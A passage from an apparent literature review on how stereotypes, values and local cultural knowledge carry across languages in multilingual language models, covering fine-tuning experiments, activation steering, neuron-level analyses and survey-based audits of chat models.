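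All three models leaked stereotypes between languages. The leakage went in every direction rather than mainly out of English, and it included positive and neutral associations as well as negative ones. GPT-3.5 had the most leakage, and Hindi was the most affected language. When a group was unfamiliar outside its own country, the stereotypes held there tended to shape the group's associations in other languages too. This makes sense, because text in those languages would contain few competing views of, say, the Hui people of China.

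The study is weaker evidence than a training experiment because it compared finished models and did not vary their training data. Stereotypes in the four countries were also fairly similar, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.65, so it is hard to tell which country a shared stereotype came from. In addition, L came from small BERT models even when the model being tested was GPT-3.5. A Hindi-only model as capable as GPT-3.5 might have learned some of the same associations from Hindi text alone, in which case they did not leak from another language.

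These models are now old, and newer studies of stereotypes disagree about how much languages share. *EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models in English and 29 other European languages. Everywhere, the strongest stereotypes were that women are beautiful, empathetic and neat, and that men are leaders, strong, tough and professional. This could be leakage, or European writers may express the same stereotypes in every language. By contrast, *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the same models stereotyped at different rates in English and Swahili, especially on culturally specific topics, and concluded that bias "transforms rather than transfers". A literature review in *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found no single pattern across languages.

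### The same text in different languages

Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024), in *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, measured values directly. They tested mT5 with 237 fill-in-the-blank statements that other researchers had adapted from the World Values Survey. In one, it is "__ to do interesting work", and the model's answer is whichever of "important" and "unimportant" it assigns the higher probability. Professional translators had put the statements into 13 languages, including German, Korean, Serbian, Tagalog and Urdu. Each language is spoken mainly in one country or small region, so the team could compare the model's answers with that country's survey results.

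They then fine-tuned the model on passages from the Bible, the Quran or Wikipedia in Farsi, Hindi, Korean or Russian, and separately on English news articles. The model trained without labels by filling in missing stretches of text, as it had in pre-training. For each of the first three sources, the sentences were translations of each other, so the language varied while the content stayed the same.

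Fine-tuning on 2,000 sentences of the Bible or Quran changed between 9% and 43% of the model's answers, depending on the languages involved. But fine-tuning on Wikipedia and news articles changed between 7% and 35%, so much of the effect did not depend on religious content. The model probably had so slight a preference for many of its answers that almost any further training could change them.

For each test language, fine-tuning changed much the same answers whichever language the model had trained on. On average, only 14% of the changes were unique to one fine-tuning language. If fine-tuning on Korean text brought in Korean values, it should have changed different answers from fine-tuning on Russian text. Which answers changed depended more on the language of the question than on the fine-tuning language. The direction of change was usually similar too, although fine-tuning on the Farsi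 Bible moved answers in many languages in a different direction from the other translations.

The team also estimated which 100 training sentences had contributed most to each change. When two fine-tuning languages caused the same change, fewer than 5% of these sentences were translations of each other. If a verse's meaning had changed the model's answer, the same verse should have been influential in both languages. But within one fine-tuning language, the influential sentences overlapped much more across test languages, with an overlap of up to 62% for Russian.

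Fine-tuning often brought the model's answers closer to human ones, but not necessarily to those of people from the country where the language is spoken. The team compared the model's answers in each test language with survey results from Germany, Pakistan, Serbia and Vietnam. After fine-tuning on the Bible, agreement rose in 28 of the 52 comparisons. The Tagalog answers became more like those of all four countries. The German answers' correlation with Germany's survey results rose by 0.11, but their correlation with Serbia's rose by 0.26. The Serbian answers moved away from Serbia's results. Overall agreement with the surveys remained low.

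Fine-tuning on several languages together best preserved the differences between cultures. To measure this, the team calculated how similar the model's answers were for every pair of test languages, and correlated these similarities with those between the corresponding countries' survey results. A high correlation means, for instance, that if Romanians and Serbians agree more than Serbians and Pakistanis do, the model's answers in their languages do too. The models below each trained on 10,000 sentences of the Bible in total:

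| Fine-tuning language | Correlation with human data |
|---|---|
| None | 0.12 |
| Farsi | 0.19 |
| Korean | 0.34 |
| Hindi | 0.36 |
| Russian | 0.43 |
| All four together | 0.55 |

Fine-tuning on one language pushed the answers in all the test languages in a similar direction and made them more alike, while fine-tuning on four languages kept them more distinct. The model reproduced the distances between countries fairly well but still got many of the countries' answers wrong.

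In the moral-dilemma study, Lee and colleagues also found that training on English or Chinese alone lowered the score in that language, while training on a different language raised it. They suggest that single-language training can reinforce cultural biases, but this is speculative because their test doesn't measure bias.

The mT5 results are strong evidence against the simple claim that a model copies the values of whatever language it trains on. But they don't test the main way norms could spread in zero-shot transfer, which is through labels from a language's speakers. A Korean Bible contains the Bible's views, not those of Korean annotators, and nothing in mT5's training indicated which answers Koreans would consider right. So the experiment shows that a language carries few values by itself, though its speakers' labels might still carry many.

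### Explicit judgements carry over

In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) trained two small chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Microsoft's Phi 3.5, on explicit judgements. They used 10,000 statements from English-language party manifestos, half left-wing and half right-wing, and trained the models to agree with one side and disagree with the other. They then asked each model whether it agreed with 239 political statements in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish.

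The models' answers moved politically left or right by nearly the same amount in all five languages. The only significant difference between languages appeared after right-wing training, in Llama's answers about expanding the welfare state. The results were similar when the team had the models write opinionated summaries instead. No Germans helped choose the preferred answers, but the models' German answers changed along with the English ones, as the theory of zero-shot transfer predicts.

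Weeber and colleagues note that their result differs from the one for mT5, and suggest that the topic or the choice of languages may be the reason. The training method may also explain the difference, since their models learned to prefer one opinion to another, whereas mT5 only learned to fill gaps in text. All five of their languages are Western and have plenty of training text, so opinions might not carry over as evenly to a language like Hausa.

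Training in English can also bring in values that most English speakers don't hold. For *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025) had a large model role-play English conversations between people from Britain, China, Germany, Japan and Mexico, such as a mentor and a student discussing a research project. They trained smaller models on these conversations and on explanations of what each speaker intended. They then gave the smaller models the profiles of 1,000 real survey respondents per country and had them answer 44 World Values Survey questions as those people.

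In English, training on social content raised the share of Llama 3.1 8B's answers that matched the respondent's own from 31.6% to 39.7%. Training on maths problems instead raised it only to about 33%, so the social content seems to matter. Results also improved when the questions were asked in Chinese, German, Japanese and Spanish, even for a version of Alibaba's Qwen model that had not improved in English.

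This test is less independent than it seems, because the role-play instructions described each culture using Hofstede's dimensions and the Inglehart-Welzel map, which summarises answers to the World Values Survey. The models may therefore have learned a simplified version of the survey results that the team later tested them on. Even so, the improvement in other languages shows that the language of the training data need not determine the values it teaches. For example, English conversations about Japanese people can make a model's Japanese answers more like those of Japanese respondents.

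Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Values, Different Languages?*, changed models' answers without any further training. They wrote dilemmas around twelve "Chinese Social Values", including harmony, patriotism and integrity. In each, one option upholds the value and the other sacrifices it, usually for personal or short-term gain. For each value, they averaged the model's internal activity for the two kinds of option and took the difference as a direction, v. While the model was answering a new question, they added a multiple of this direction to its activity:

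h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activity at one layer of the network, h′ is the altered activity, and α sets the strength of the change. Directions calculated from the Chinese dilemmas made models favour the value-upholding options in Arabic, English, Japanese, Russian and Spanish as well. Xu and colleagues conclude that languages partly share the representations involved.

It is unclear whether these values are distinctively Chinese. The twelve match the Chinese government's official list of "core socialist values", and the scenarios came from reports in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. But most people in any country would probably say that integrity is better than personal gain. Before any steering, one of the Qwen models showed stronger support in English than in Chinese for the options that uphold these values. The steering result shows that a value direction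 can work across languages, but it is weaker evidence on whether a contested local norm would carry over in the same way.

These newer studies confirm that changing a model through one language can change its answers in others. None of them repeats the comparison that separated the effects of multilingual pre-training from those of English labels, so the finding that pre-training usually adds more bias still comes from experiments on mBERT.

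Teaching a model the right survey answers may not help it much with offensive language. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, trained a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B on World Values Survey data for each of ten cultures, then tested every version on offensive-language datasets from all ten. They found no tendency for versions to do best on posts from their own culture. If survey values had taught the model local norms, the Korean version, for example, should have done best on Korean posts.

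They summarised the results as follows:

D = (1/n) Σ [M(i, i) / maxⱼ M(j, i)]

M(j, i) is the F1 score of the version trained on culture j when tested on culture i, and n is the number of cultures. D is 1 if every culture's own version does best on its posts. For the instruction-tuned version of Llama, D was 0.76, meaning that a culture's own version scored 76% as well as the best one on average. D is an imperfect measure, since ten identical models would also score 1, but the individual scores also clearly show that cultures' own versions did not consistently do best.

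Survey training raised the basic model's average F1 from 24 to 27 out of 100 but lowered the instruction-trained model's from 30 to 28. It also reduced the share of unusable answers, such as nonsense, from 20% to 15% for the basic model and from 21% to 11% for the instruction-trained one. Adilazuarda and colleagues therefore attribute the gains to the models following instructions better rather than understanding local values. Adding descriptions of how people in each culture behave in everyday situations made the versions more distinct from one another.

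### From test sentences to real use

None of these experiments measured how often a deployed system would treat someone unfairly. The test sentences, such as "The conversation with him was irritating", are much simpler than what people post online. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues warn that their tests can find the biases they were designed to detect but cannot rule out others, and they cite research showing that results from such templates can be brittle. Their Spanish translator was from Spain, so the Spanish results may not hold for Mexican or Argentine Spanish.

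Counterfactual evaluation also works only when changing the group should leave the answer the same. This is reasonable for sentiment, but Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues point out that it doesn't hold for hate speech. Telling tourists to go home is rude, while telling immigrants to go home may be hate speech. A good filter could be right to label the two sentences differently, so the bias formula can't simply be applied to a moderation system.

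Even for sentiment, the harm depends on what an organisation does with the scores. Suppose a company hides every review that scores 1 or 2. If its classifier lowers 12 out of 100 reviews that mention a minority from 5 to 4, the bias is 0.12 and the company hides none of them. If it lowers 3 out of 100 from 5 to 1, the bias is also 0.12, but the company wrongly hides three.

The survey experiments are even further from real decisions. Users rarely ask a chat model to choose between "important" and "unimportant", and a model that matches a country's survey answers may still misjudge that country's insults, as the Llama results suggest. Commercial systems also combine models with keyword lists, written policies and human reviewers, which could correct an imported bias or make it worse. Researchers would need records of actual decisions, broken down by language and group, to find out how many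 people lose posts or accounts because of this bias.

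## Evidence from inside models: shared representations and lost local answers

Multilingual models process different languages partly in the same way, so a fact learned from English text can help with a question in Greek. This sharing can also lead to wrong answers when the right answer depends on where the user lives. Experiments on models' internal activity suggest that making the representations of different languages more similar improves answers to questions that have the same answer everywhere, but worsens answers to questions that depend on place. Most of this evidence is about facts and customs, and only a little is about moral values.

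### How researchers compare languages inside a model

A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each piece of text, each layer produces a vector of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. Researchers give the model the same sentence in several languages and record the activations at each layer. They often reduce each vector to two numbers and plot each sentence as a dot to see whether the dots group by language.

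A model's representations of different languages tend to be most similar in its middle layers. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that models share representations across languages in their internal layers, then use language-specific processes in later layers to produce the output. Sharing helps with facts because the model does not have to learn each one separately in every language.

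Languages do not merge completely inside models. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied all 28 pairs of eight Germanic and Romance languages in three models. For each pair, they averaged the differences between the vectors of translated words to get a direction from one language to the other. After they adjusted for correlations in the model's vocabulary, the directions for pairs with no language in common were mostly close to perpendicular, so moving a sentence along one would barely change its position along another. The remaining overlap was greater between more similar languages. A change meant for Spanish might therefore also affect Portuguese.

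Such comparisons show only correlations, because a model may not use a pattern that researchers can find in its activations. To test for a cause, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes. They can disable part of the model (ablation), copy activations from one run into another (activation patching) or add a chosen direction (steering). The experiment with value directions derived from Chinese dilemmas used steering. Marinov and colleagues changed the probabilities of the model's next words by adding their language directions, but gained little control over the text it wrote.

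### Why 911 is sometimes the wrong answer

*Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) illustrates the problem with two questions. The percentage of the human body that is water is the same everywhere, so a model that learned it in English should give the same answer in Korean. But the emergency number varies by country, and a model that developers have pushed towards English may answer 911 in every language.

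Models often give American answers to questions asked in other languages. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 44 questions about matters such as laws, dates and measurements, without naming a country. One reply to the emergency-number question in Spanish was "911", which is right for Mexico but wrong for Spain. Across 11 languages other than English, 50% of responses included the American answer, while coincidence would account for only 26%.

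Chat training increased this American tilt in every model family the team compared. But chat models also list more answers per question, and the two increases were strongly correlated (0.95). In 17.5% of responses, the model gave a correct local answer but needlessly added the American one. In 6.5%, it replaced the local answer with the American one.

### What four alignment methods gain and lose

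Han and colleagues tested whether drawing languages together causes a model to lose local answers. They started with the pre-trained version of Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters and 48 layers. They then applied four methods, using Arabic, Chinese, Greek, Indonesian, Korean and Spanish:

- **Multilingual instruction tuning** trains the model on 6,000 English requests and responses, along with machine translations into the other languages. Nothing forces the activations together, but the parallel content encourages it.
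- **Middle-layer alignment** alternates this training with a second objective, which pulls the activations for a sentence and its translation together at layer 24 and pushes unrelated sentences apart.
- **Cross-lingual optimisation** trains the model to prefer a response in the language of the question over the equivalent response in another language. The aim is to make what it can do in English available in, say, Greek.
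- **English steering** involves no training. The researchers average the difference between the model's activations for English questions and for their translations, then add this vector at layer 20 while the model answers.

Han and colleagues scored the results on two multiple-choice tests. Global MMLU covers academic and professional subjects, where the right answer should not depend on the language. BLEnD covers food, sport, family, holidays and other parts of everyday life in particular countries. They removed the country's name from each BLEnD question, so the model had to infer it from the language. They counted Spain's answers as correct for Spanish and Algeria's for Arabic.

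They then placed each method on two axes, both measured as changes from the original, unaligned model:

transfer = universal accuracy after alignment − universal accuracy before

localization = local accuracy after alignment − local accuracy before

Averaged over the six languages, the results were:

| Method | Universal accuracy (%) | Transfer (points) | Local accuracy (%) | Localization (points) |
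|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned model | 58.9 | – | 47.6 | – |
| English steering | 59.1 | +0.3 | 47.0 | −0.6 |
| Multilingual instruction tuning | 59.7 | +0.9 | 46.9 | −0.7 |
| Cross-lingual optimisation | 60.8 | +1.9 | 44.3 | −3.4 |
| Middle-layer alignment | 61.2 | +2.3 | 45.0 | −2.7 |

Every method improved the universal score and lowered the local one, and the two methods with the largest universal gains also had the largest local losses. The losses varied greatly by language. Cross-lingual optimisation lowered the local score by 7.2 points in Arabic but only 0.7 in Chinese, while middle-layer alignment lowered it by 6.1 points in Greek and 0.2 in Spanish. As training went on, the models also became more likely to choose an American or British answer to a question in another language.

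The experiment shows that these methods caused the losses, but it doesn't show that they did so by bringing representations closer together. Han and colleagues trained the two strongest methods with a learning rate ten times that of instruction tuning, so each training step could change the model much more. Larger changes can make a model lose knowledge, whatever their purpose. The training examples were also translations of English conversations, which may have taught the model English-speaking habits directly. English steering avoids both problems because it doesn't change the model's parameters, and it lowered the score by only 0.6 points.

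BLEnD also measures knowledge of local life and customs, not moral values. Losing the correct answer about what Algerians usually eat for breakfast does not imply that a model's answers about divorce have become more American. The experiment shows how a model can lose local distinctions in general, but the loss may be much larger or smaller for judgements about what is offensive.

### Recovering local answers

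A model that gives a wrong local answer may still contain the right one. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour pumpkins are, and it answered orange. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered green. Across seven models and several languages, accuracy was usually more than 10 percentage points higher for questions in English that named the user's country than for questions in the local language that named no country.

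When Veselovsky and colleagues named the country in requests for short stories, the stories became more alike and more stereotypical. So they steered the model instead, using the average difference between its activations for the same questions with and without a country. This improved local answers without making the stories more uniform. A steering vector derived from one task, such as choosing a likely local name, also worked on others.

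Han and colleagues used the same technique to measure how much local knowledge remains after alignment. For universal questions, the representations of different languages merged in the middle layers, but for local questions they stayed apart until deeper in the network. English steering worked best at layer 20 and local steering at layer 28. The two steering vectors were nearly at right angles at layer 28, so local steering there should interfere little with the shared knowledge.

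The team therefore combined English steering at layer 20 with local steering at layer 28, and called the combination Surgical Steering. Accuracy on the local test changed as follows:

| Model | No steering (%) | Local steering, layer 20 (%) | Local steering, layer 28 (%) | Surgical Steering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned | 47.6 | 48.7 | 55.3 | 55.4 |
| After multilingual instruction tuning | 46.9 | 48.1 | 54.5 | 54.4 |
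| After cross-lingual optimisation | 44.3 | 45.4 | 51.9 | 50.9 |

Surgical Steering raised the score of the model trained with cross-lingual optimisation by 6.7 points, to well above the original model's unsteered score. But it raised the original model's score even more, so the gap between the two grew from 3.4 points to 4.5. Nearly all the improvement came from local steering at layer 28. Adding English steering barely changed local accuracy and raised the original model's universal score only from 59.2% to 59.4%.

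Steering is an intervention, so these results show that the added vector causes the model to give more local answers. Han and colleagues conclude that alignment suppresses much of the local knowledge and permanently erases some of it. Suppression is well supported, but permanent erasure is less certain because another method might recover knowledge that one vector does not. They derived the local vector from 100 BLEnD questions, so it may work less well on other kinds of questions.

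Developers who push a model towards English may also give up an advantage of the local language. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tested about 80 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on questions in English and 13 other languages. They estimated each model's ability on a scale that allows for the difficulty of the questions, then calculated

knowledge gap = (local − English ability on local questions) − (local − English ability on general questions)

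The second bracket measures how much worse the model handles the local language in general. It averaged −0.79, so a model with a 50% chance of answering a general question correctly in English would have only about a 31% chance in the local language. After correcting for this general gap, Zhang and colleagues found that the local language gave better access to local knowledge in 98% of cases.

This correlation in models' answers has another possible explanation. The team had Claude translate the local questions into English, and even a good translation can lose a clue to the answer. If some concepts have no English counterpart, as Hsieh and Lian argue, questions that involve them would lose even more in translation.

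### Neurons tied to particular cultures

Local knowledge also depends heavily on a small number of a model's neurons, the individual units within its layers. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, looked for these neurons in six models. They first estimated how much each neuron contributed to correct answers on BLEnD:

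contribution ≈ activation × rate at which the answer's probability changes with that activation

This approximates how much the probability would fall if the neuron were inactive. The team then removed neurons that responded only to the answer format or to country names, which left less than 1% of the total.

Silencing the neurons that helped with many cultures lowered Gemma 3 12B's accuracy on BLEnD from 64% to 38%, while silencing the same number of random neurons left it at about 64%. The largest fall in any model was 30 points. These results are evidence that the neurons contribute causally to answering questions about culture. However, the neurons were not purely cultural, since silencing them in Llama 3.1 8B also lowered accuracy on a test of common sense from 77% to 52%.

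Yamamoto and colleagues also identified neurons tied to single countries. Silencing the Mexican neurons in each model hurt performance most, on average, on questions about Mexico, followed by questions about Spain. Their average ranks for damage among the 16 countries were 1.2 and 3.8. The leading Iranian neuron also contributed to answering questions about Azerbaijan, which borders Iran but whose main language belongs to a different family from Persian. So the overlap seems to follow shared history and geography as well as language. The experiment shows that questions about different countries depend on some of the same neurons, but it doesn't explain why.

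The evidence on values is weaker. Silencing a country's neurons had a less clear effect on questions about etiquette. Silencing the general neurons made four of the six models worse at predicting World Values Survey answers, but phi-4 and Falcon 3 got slightly better. These neurons probably store knowledge of how people live more than judgements about how people should live.

Ordinary fine-tuning can disturb this knowledge. Yamamoto and colleagues trained Gemma on two English tasks with little cultural content, such as judging whether a sentence answers a question, and updated only about a tenth of its parameters each time. Gemma improved at the tasks whichever parts they updated. But its scores on cultural tests fell when they updated the parts with the most cultural neurons, and hardly changed when they updated parts with none. The two sets of parts also came from different layers, so the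 neurons may not fully explain the difference. A developer who fine-tunes a classifier in English could check whether the model loses local knowledge.

These neurons were mostly in the early and middle layers. Han and colleagues, however, found that local steering worked best slightly past the middle of the same Gemma model. The two results are compatible if the model first retrieves facts about several countries and later selects one country, but neither team tested this.

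In *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, Floro and Benedetto (2026) also distinguish between having knowledge and using it. In each of eight models, they found two or three attention heads (components that move information between words) that help link a cultural item to the group it belongs to. Cutting the relevant connections weakened the link by 9% to 23%, so the heads have a causal role. The models contained three to six times more knowledge about these links than they used. Strengthening the heads helped the models treat groups differently where the context called for it, but raised accuracy by only one to three points.

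### Following a stereotype to the output

To remove a stereotype, a developer has to know where it affects the answer, which may not be where it is easiest to detect. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* examined this in versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with 8 or 9 billion parameters. In one test item, a grandfather and grandson try to book a cab by phone, and the question is which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. Given no further information, Llama chose the grandfather in Dutch, English and Spanish, but correctly declined to choose in Turkish. When the story said that the grandson was struggling, Llama still chose the grandfather in Dutch.

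The team used three methods, which provide different kinds of evidence. The first was probing, which gives only correlational evidence. They trained a simple classifier to tell from the activations whether a text ended with the correct answer or the stereotyped one. The classifier did best in the middle layers or somewhat later, with an F1 score of about 0.85 for Llama.

They then used an approximation to activation patching to estimate how much each layer influenced the answer. This influence peaked at the final layer in all three models. The two peaks were 36% to 53% of the network's depth apart. The estimate is closer to causal evidence than probing is, but the researchers did not replace the activations. Influence might also peak at the last layer because that layer feeds directly into the output.

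Finally, they broke the activations down into features, patterns that often correspond to recognisable concepts such as old age or kinship. They then silenced the features one at a time, which does test for a cause. Silencing a feature sometimes reduced the bias and sometimes increased it. Only 6% to 18% of the features had similar effects across English, Spanish and Dutch, and none had similar effects across social categories such as age and gender.

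A fix that works in English may therefore do nothing in Dutch, or make the bias there worse. The exact percentages are less reliable because they depend on the team's cutoff for "similar" and on the tool that extracts the features. With the two tools trained on multilingual text, removing a feature had an average effect close to zero.

### Moving one value moves another

*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) deals most directly with values among these experiments on models' internals. The researchers tried to steer three small models (3 to 4 billion parameters) along the two Inglehart-Welzel axes. Because models often give neutral replies to survey questions, the researchers turned the survey's topics into 600 English dilemmas with two options. In one, a company is considering replacing religious holidays with elective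 ones, and the model must support or oppose the change. The model's score is the probability it gives to one option relative to the other.

They derived a steering vector for each axis from the options at its two ends. Ideally, adding the vector would change the model's position on that axis alone. They measured how far this was from happening with an entanglement ratio:

E = movement along the other axis / movement along the intended axis

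A ratio of 0 means the other axis does not move, and 1 means it moves as far as the steered one. The average was 0.72 for Llama, 0.77 for Gemma and 0.81 for Qwen. Steering a model towards traditional answers about religion and authority could therefore also change its answers about homosexuality or trust in strangers, which belong to the other axis. Adding a description of a person from the target country reduced Llama's ratio to 0.53 but lowered the other two models' ratios much less. With the description, Llama's ratio was still 0.83 for workplace dilemmas, compared with 0.36 for legal ones.

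The steering caused both movements, so this is more than a correlation within the model, but it is less clear what links the axes. Dang and colleagues point out that the axes also correlate across countries in the World Values Survey, at 0.47, and suggest that the models reflect this pattern. But a correlation between countries is a different kind of measure from movement within a model, and the dilemmas themselves may link the axes if options written to sound secular also tend to sound self-expressive.

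The dilemmas may not measure values equally well on every topic either. When the team gave matching survey questions and dilemmas to 65 people in Vietnam, their answers to the two were significantly related on six of the ten topics. Steering also lowered Gemma's accuracy on a general knowledge test from 61% to as low as 53%. And because all the dilemmas were in English, the experiment did not test whether the same vectors would move a model's values in Vietnamese or Hindi.

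## Audits of chat models: does the answer follow the language or the culture?

Chat models' answers to values questions usually stay closest to survey results from a few rich, mostly Western countries, whatever language the question is in or country it names. When researchers ask the same question in several languages, the answers change, but they rarely move much closer to the views of the people who speak each language. Naming a country in the question works somewhat better than changing the language.

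The evidence comes from audits, in which researchers question a finished model without altering it. Audits are closer to what users experience than experiments on fine-tuning or internal activity, but they reveal much less about causes.

### How an audit works

Researchers ask a model a survey question, such as how justifiable divorce is on a scale from 1 to 10, in several languages. They also vary whether the prompt names a culture, for example by telling the model to answer as a Turkish person. The model is following the language if asking in Turkish is enough to bring its answers close to those of Turkish survey respondents, and the stated culture if its answers get closer only when the prompt mentions Turkey. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) uses a simple version of this design, crossing English and Chinese prompts with American and Chinese cultural instructions. *An Evaluation of Cultural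 Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compares prompts in each country's main language with prompts in English and Chinese, the main languages of the countries where the tested models were developed.

Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022) gave three early multilingual models fill-in-the-blank survey statements in 13 languages and found that the models' values varied by language but did not match the survey results. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT models' answers in English were closest to the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (Zhong, Yun and Sun, 2024) found that the same model could express different values in different languages.

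### Ten models in eleven languages

The most detailed of these audits, *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), put 63 items to ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Large. Of these items, 39 came from the World Values Survey and 24 from Hofstede's questionnaire. Each language represented one country, such as Hindi for India and Arabic for Egypt. The team compared three versions of each question:

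- in the local language, asking for the perspective of "a human"
- in the local language, asking for the perspective of a person from that country
- in English, asking for the perspective of a person from that country

The instruction to answer as a human was necessary because without it, models switched between answering as people and as software. GPT-4 sometimes rated leisure time as very important and sometimes as not at all important, on the grounds that an AI doesn't need any.

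The answers varied about as much with the language as with the named culture. To measure this, the team divided the standard deviation of the answers across countries by their mean. On the World Values Survey questions, this ratio averaged 0.16 when only the language changed and 0.18 when only the named culture changed, compared with 0.21 among people.

But the changes due to language had little to do with how people in the countries differ. For each question, the team correlated the models' answers for the 11 countries with the survey results. A high correlation means, for example, that models rate religion as more important for the countries where people do. The averages were:

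| Survey | Local language only | Local language and named culture | English and named culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey (23 questions) | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Hofstede (6 dimensions) | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.53 |

When the prompt named a culture, asking in English worked better than asking in the local language. The team suggests that models' knowledge of how cultures compare is encoded mainly in English. Some of the variation between languages may also come from translation. The official German version of the item on casual sex refers to frequently changing partners, while the Arabic version refers to sex outside a formal relationship.

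On a few questions, changing only the language reproduced differences between countries well. On a scale from 1 (very important) to 4 (not at all important), the models rated religion 1.9 on average in Arabic and 3.4 in Chinese, while Egyptians rated it 1.0 and Chinese people 3.3. DeepSeek was an exception and rated religion less important in Arabic than in Chinese.

A model can also rank countries in the right order and still be far from people's answers. Averaged over the three versions of the question, the models rated the justifiability of homosexuality at 8.2 out of 10 for India and 7.9 for Turkey, while the survey averages were 2.7 and 2.1. The models' answers were also more accepting of abortion than people's were on average, but less accepting of parents beating children.

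### Which countries the answers resemble

The same team then compared whole sets of answers. For each country, they correlated the models' answers to the 23 World Values Survey questions with those of the country's people. The last column below shows how well the answers to the language-only version matched Americans' answers instead:

| Country and language | Language only | Language and culture | English and culture | Language only, compared with Americans |
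|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, Portuguese | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| China, Chinese | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| Egypt, Arabic | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Germany, German | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| India, Hindi | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Iran, Persian | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Japan, Japanese | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Netherlands, Dutch | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
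| Russia, Russian | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Turkey, Turkish | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| United States, English | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

In seven of the ten languages other than English, the answers were closer to Americans' views than to those of the local population. Answers in Hindi, for instance, correlated at 0.70 with Americans' answers and 0.25 with Indians'. Telling the models in English to answer as an Indian person lowered the correlation with Indians' answers to 0.20.

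The models most closely matched people's answers in Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States, whichever company had developed them. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen did not stand out from the American ones. Japan is among the four closest matches because Japanese people's answers are similar to those from the other three countries.

Naming a culture in the prompt can also produce a stereotyped answer. Only 25% of Japanese respondents chose hard work as an important quality for children to learn, the lowest share of any country in the study. The models chose it 51% of the time when asked in Japanese, and 73% of the time when asked in English to answer as a Japanese person.

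The general pattern is probably reliable, since it holds across ten models and two surveys. The smaller differences are less certain, because each single-question correlation uses at most 11 countries and the team ran no significance tests. The tested models also date from 2024 or earlier.

### Whether better language skills help

If models gave foreign answers in Danish mainly because their Danish was poor, models with better Danish should give answers closer to those of Danes. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested this in *Multilingual != Multicultural* by comparing models' answers in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese with the range of answers people gave in the World Values Survey. They covered Google's Gemma models, AI2's OLMo models and successive versions of OpenAI's turbo models.

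Among the Gemma models, those with better language skills also matched local values better in all four languages, perhaps because larger models learn more about both the language and its speakers. The OLMo and OpenAI models showed no consistent relationship between language skills and cultural fit. Rystrøm and colleagues conclude that developers have to work on cultural fit separately, which is consistent with the distinction between the language gap and concept shift.

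### Newer audits disagree about the effect of language

Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) found in *GYROval* that language had only a small effect on models' choices. They wrote 224 scenarios, each with two reasonable options at opposite ends of an Inglehart-Welzel axis, and had eleven models answer them in English and Russian. A model's score is the share of its choices that are secular rather than religious on one axis, and that favour personal freedom and equality over obedience on the other.

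The average change between languages was 0.029 on the obedience axis and 0.036 on the religious axis. The largest change was DeepSeek v3.2's shift of 0.071 towards secular choices in Russian, or about 8 of the 112 scenarios on that axis. None of the changes was statistically significant across scenarios after correction for multiple comparisons. This doesn't rule out a real effect, because reliably detecting a change of 0.03 typically takes about 1,000 items, according to Didenko and colleagues.

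The small changes did not clearly favour Russian values either. In Russian, ten of the eleven models moved towards personal freedom and equality, although Russians in the World Values Survey are less accepting than Americans of homosexuality, abortion and divorce. In the 11-language audit, prompting the models in Russian also made their answers less like Russians' own than prompts aimed at other countries did. This happened with no other language. The scenarios have no human baseline, however, so nobody knows how Russians would answer them.

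An earlier study by Didenko's team found much larger language effects. Differences between languages within one model were often greater than differences between models in the same language. That study used short questions based on Hofstede's dimensions, so the type of question may explain the discrepancy. The 11-language audit partly supports this. On Hofstede's questions, changing the language moved answers more than naming a culture in English did (0.21 against 0.15), though the changes in answers hardly matched the human data. Models may be especially sensitive to the wording of such questions.

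Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, found that answers strongly followed the language when the questions were closer to ordinary use. They wrote 20 requests for advice on topics such as health, business and education, based on real conversations with chatbots, and removed cultural clues. Five small or medium-sized models answered in Brazilian Portuguese, Chinese, English, Hebrew, Hindi and Swahili. The researchers then translated the answers into English, and another model classified their cultural context, assigning most to the culture associated with the original language.

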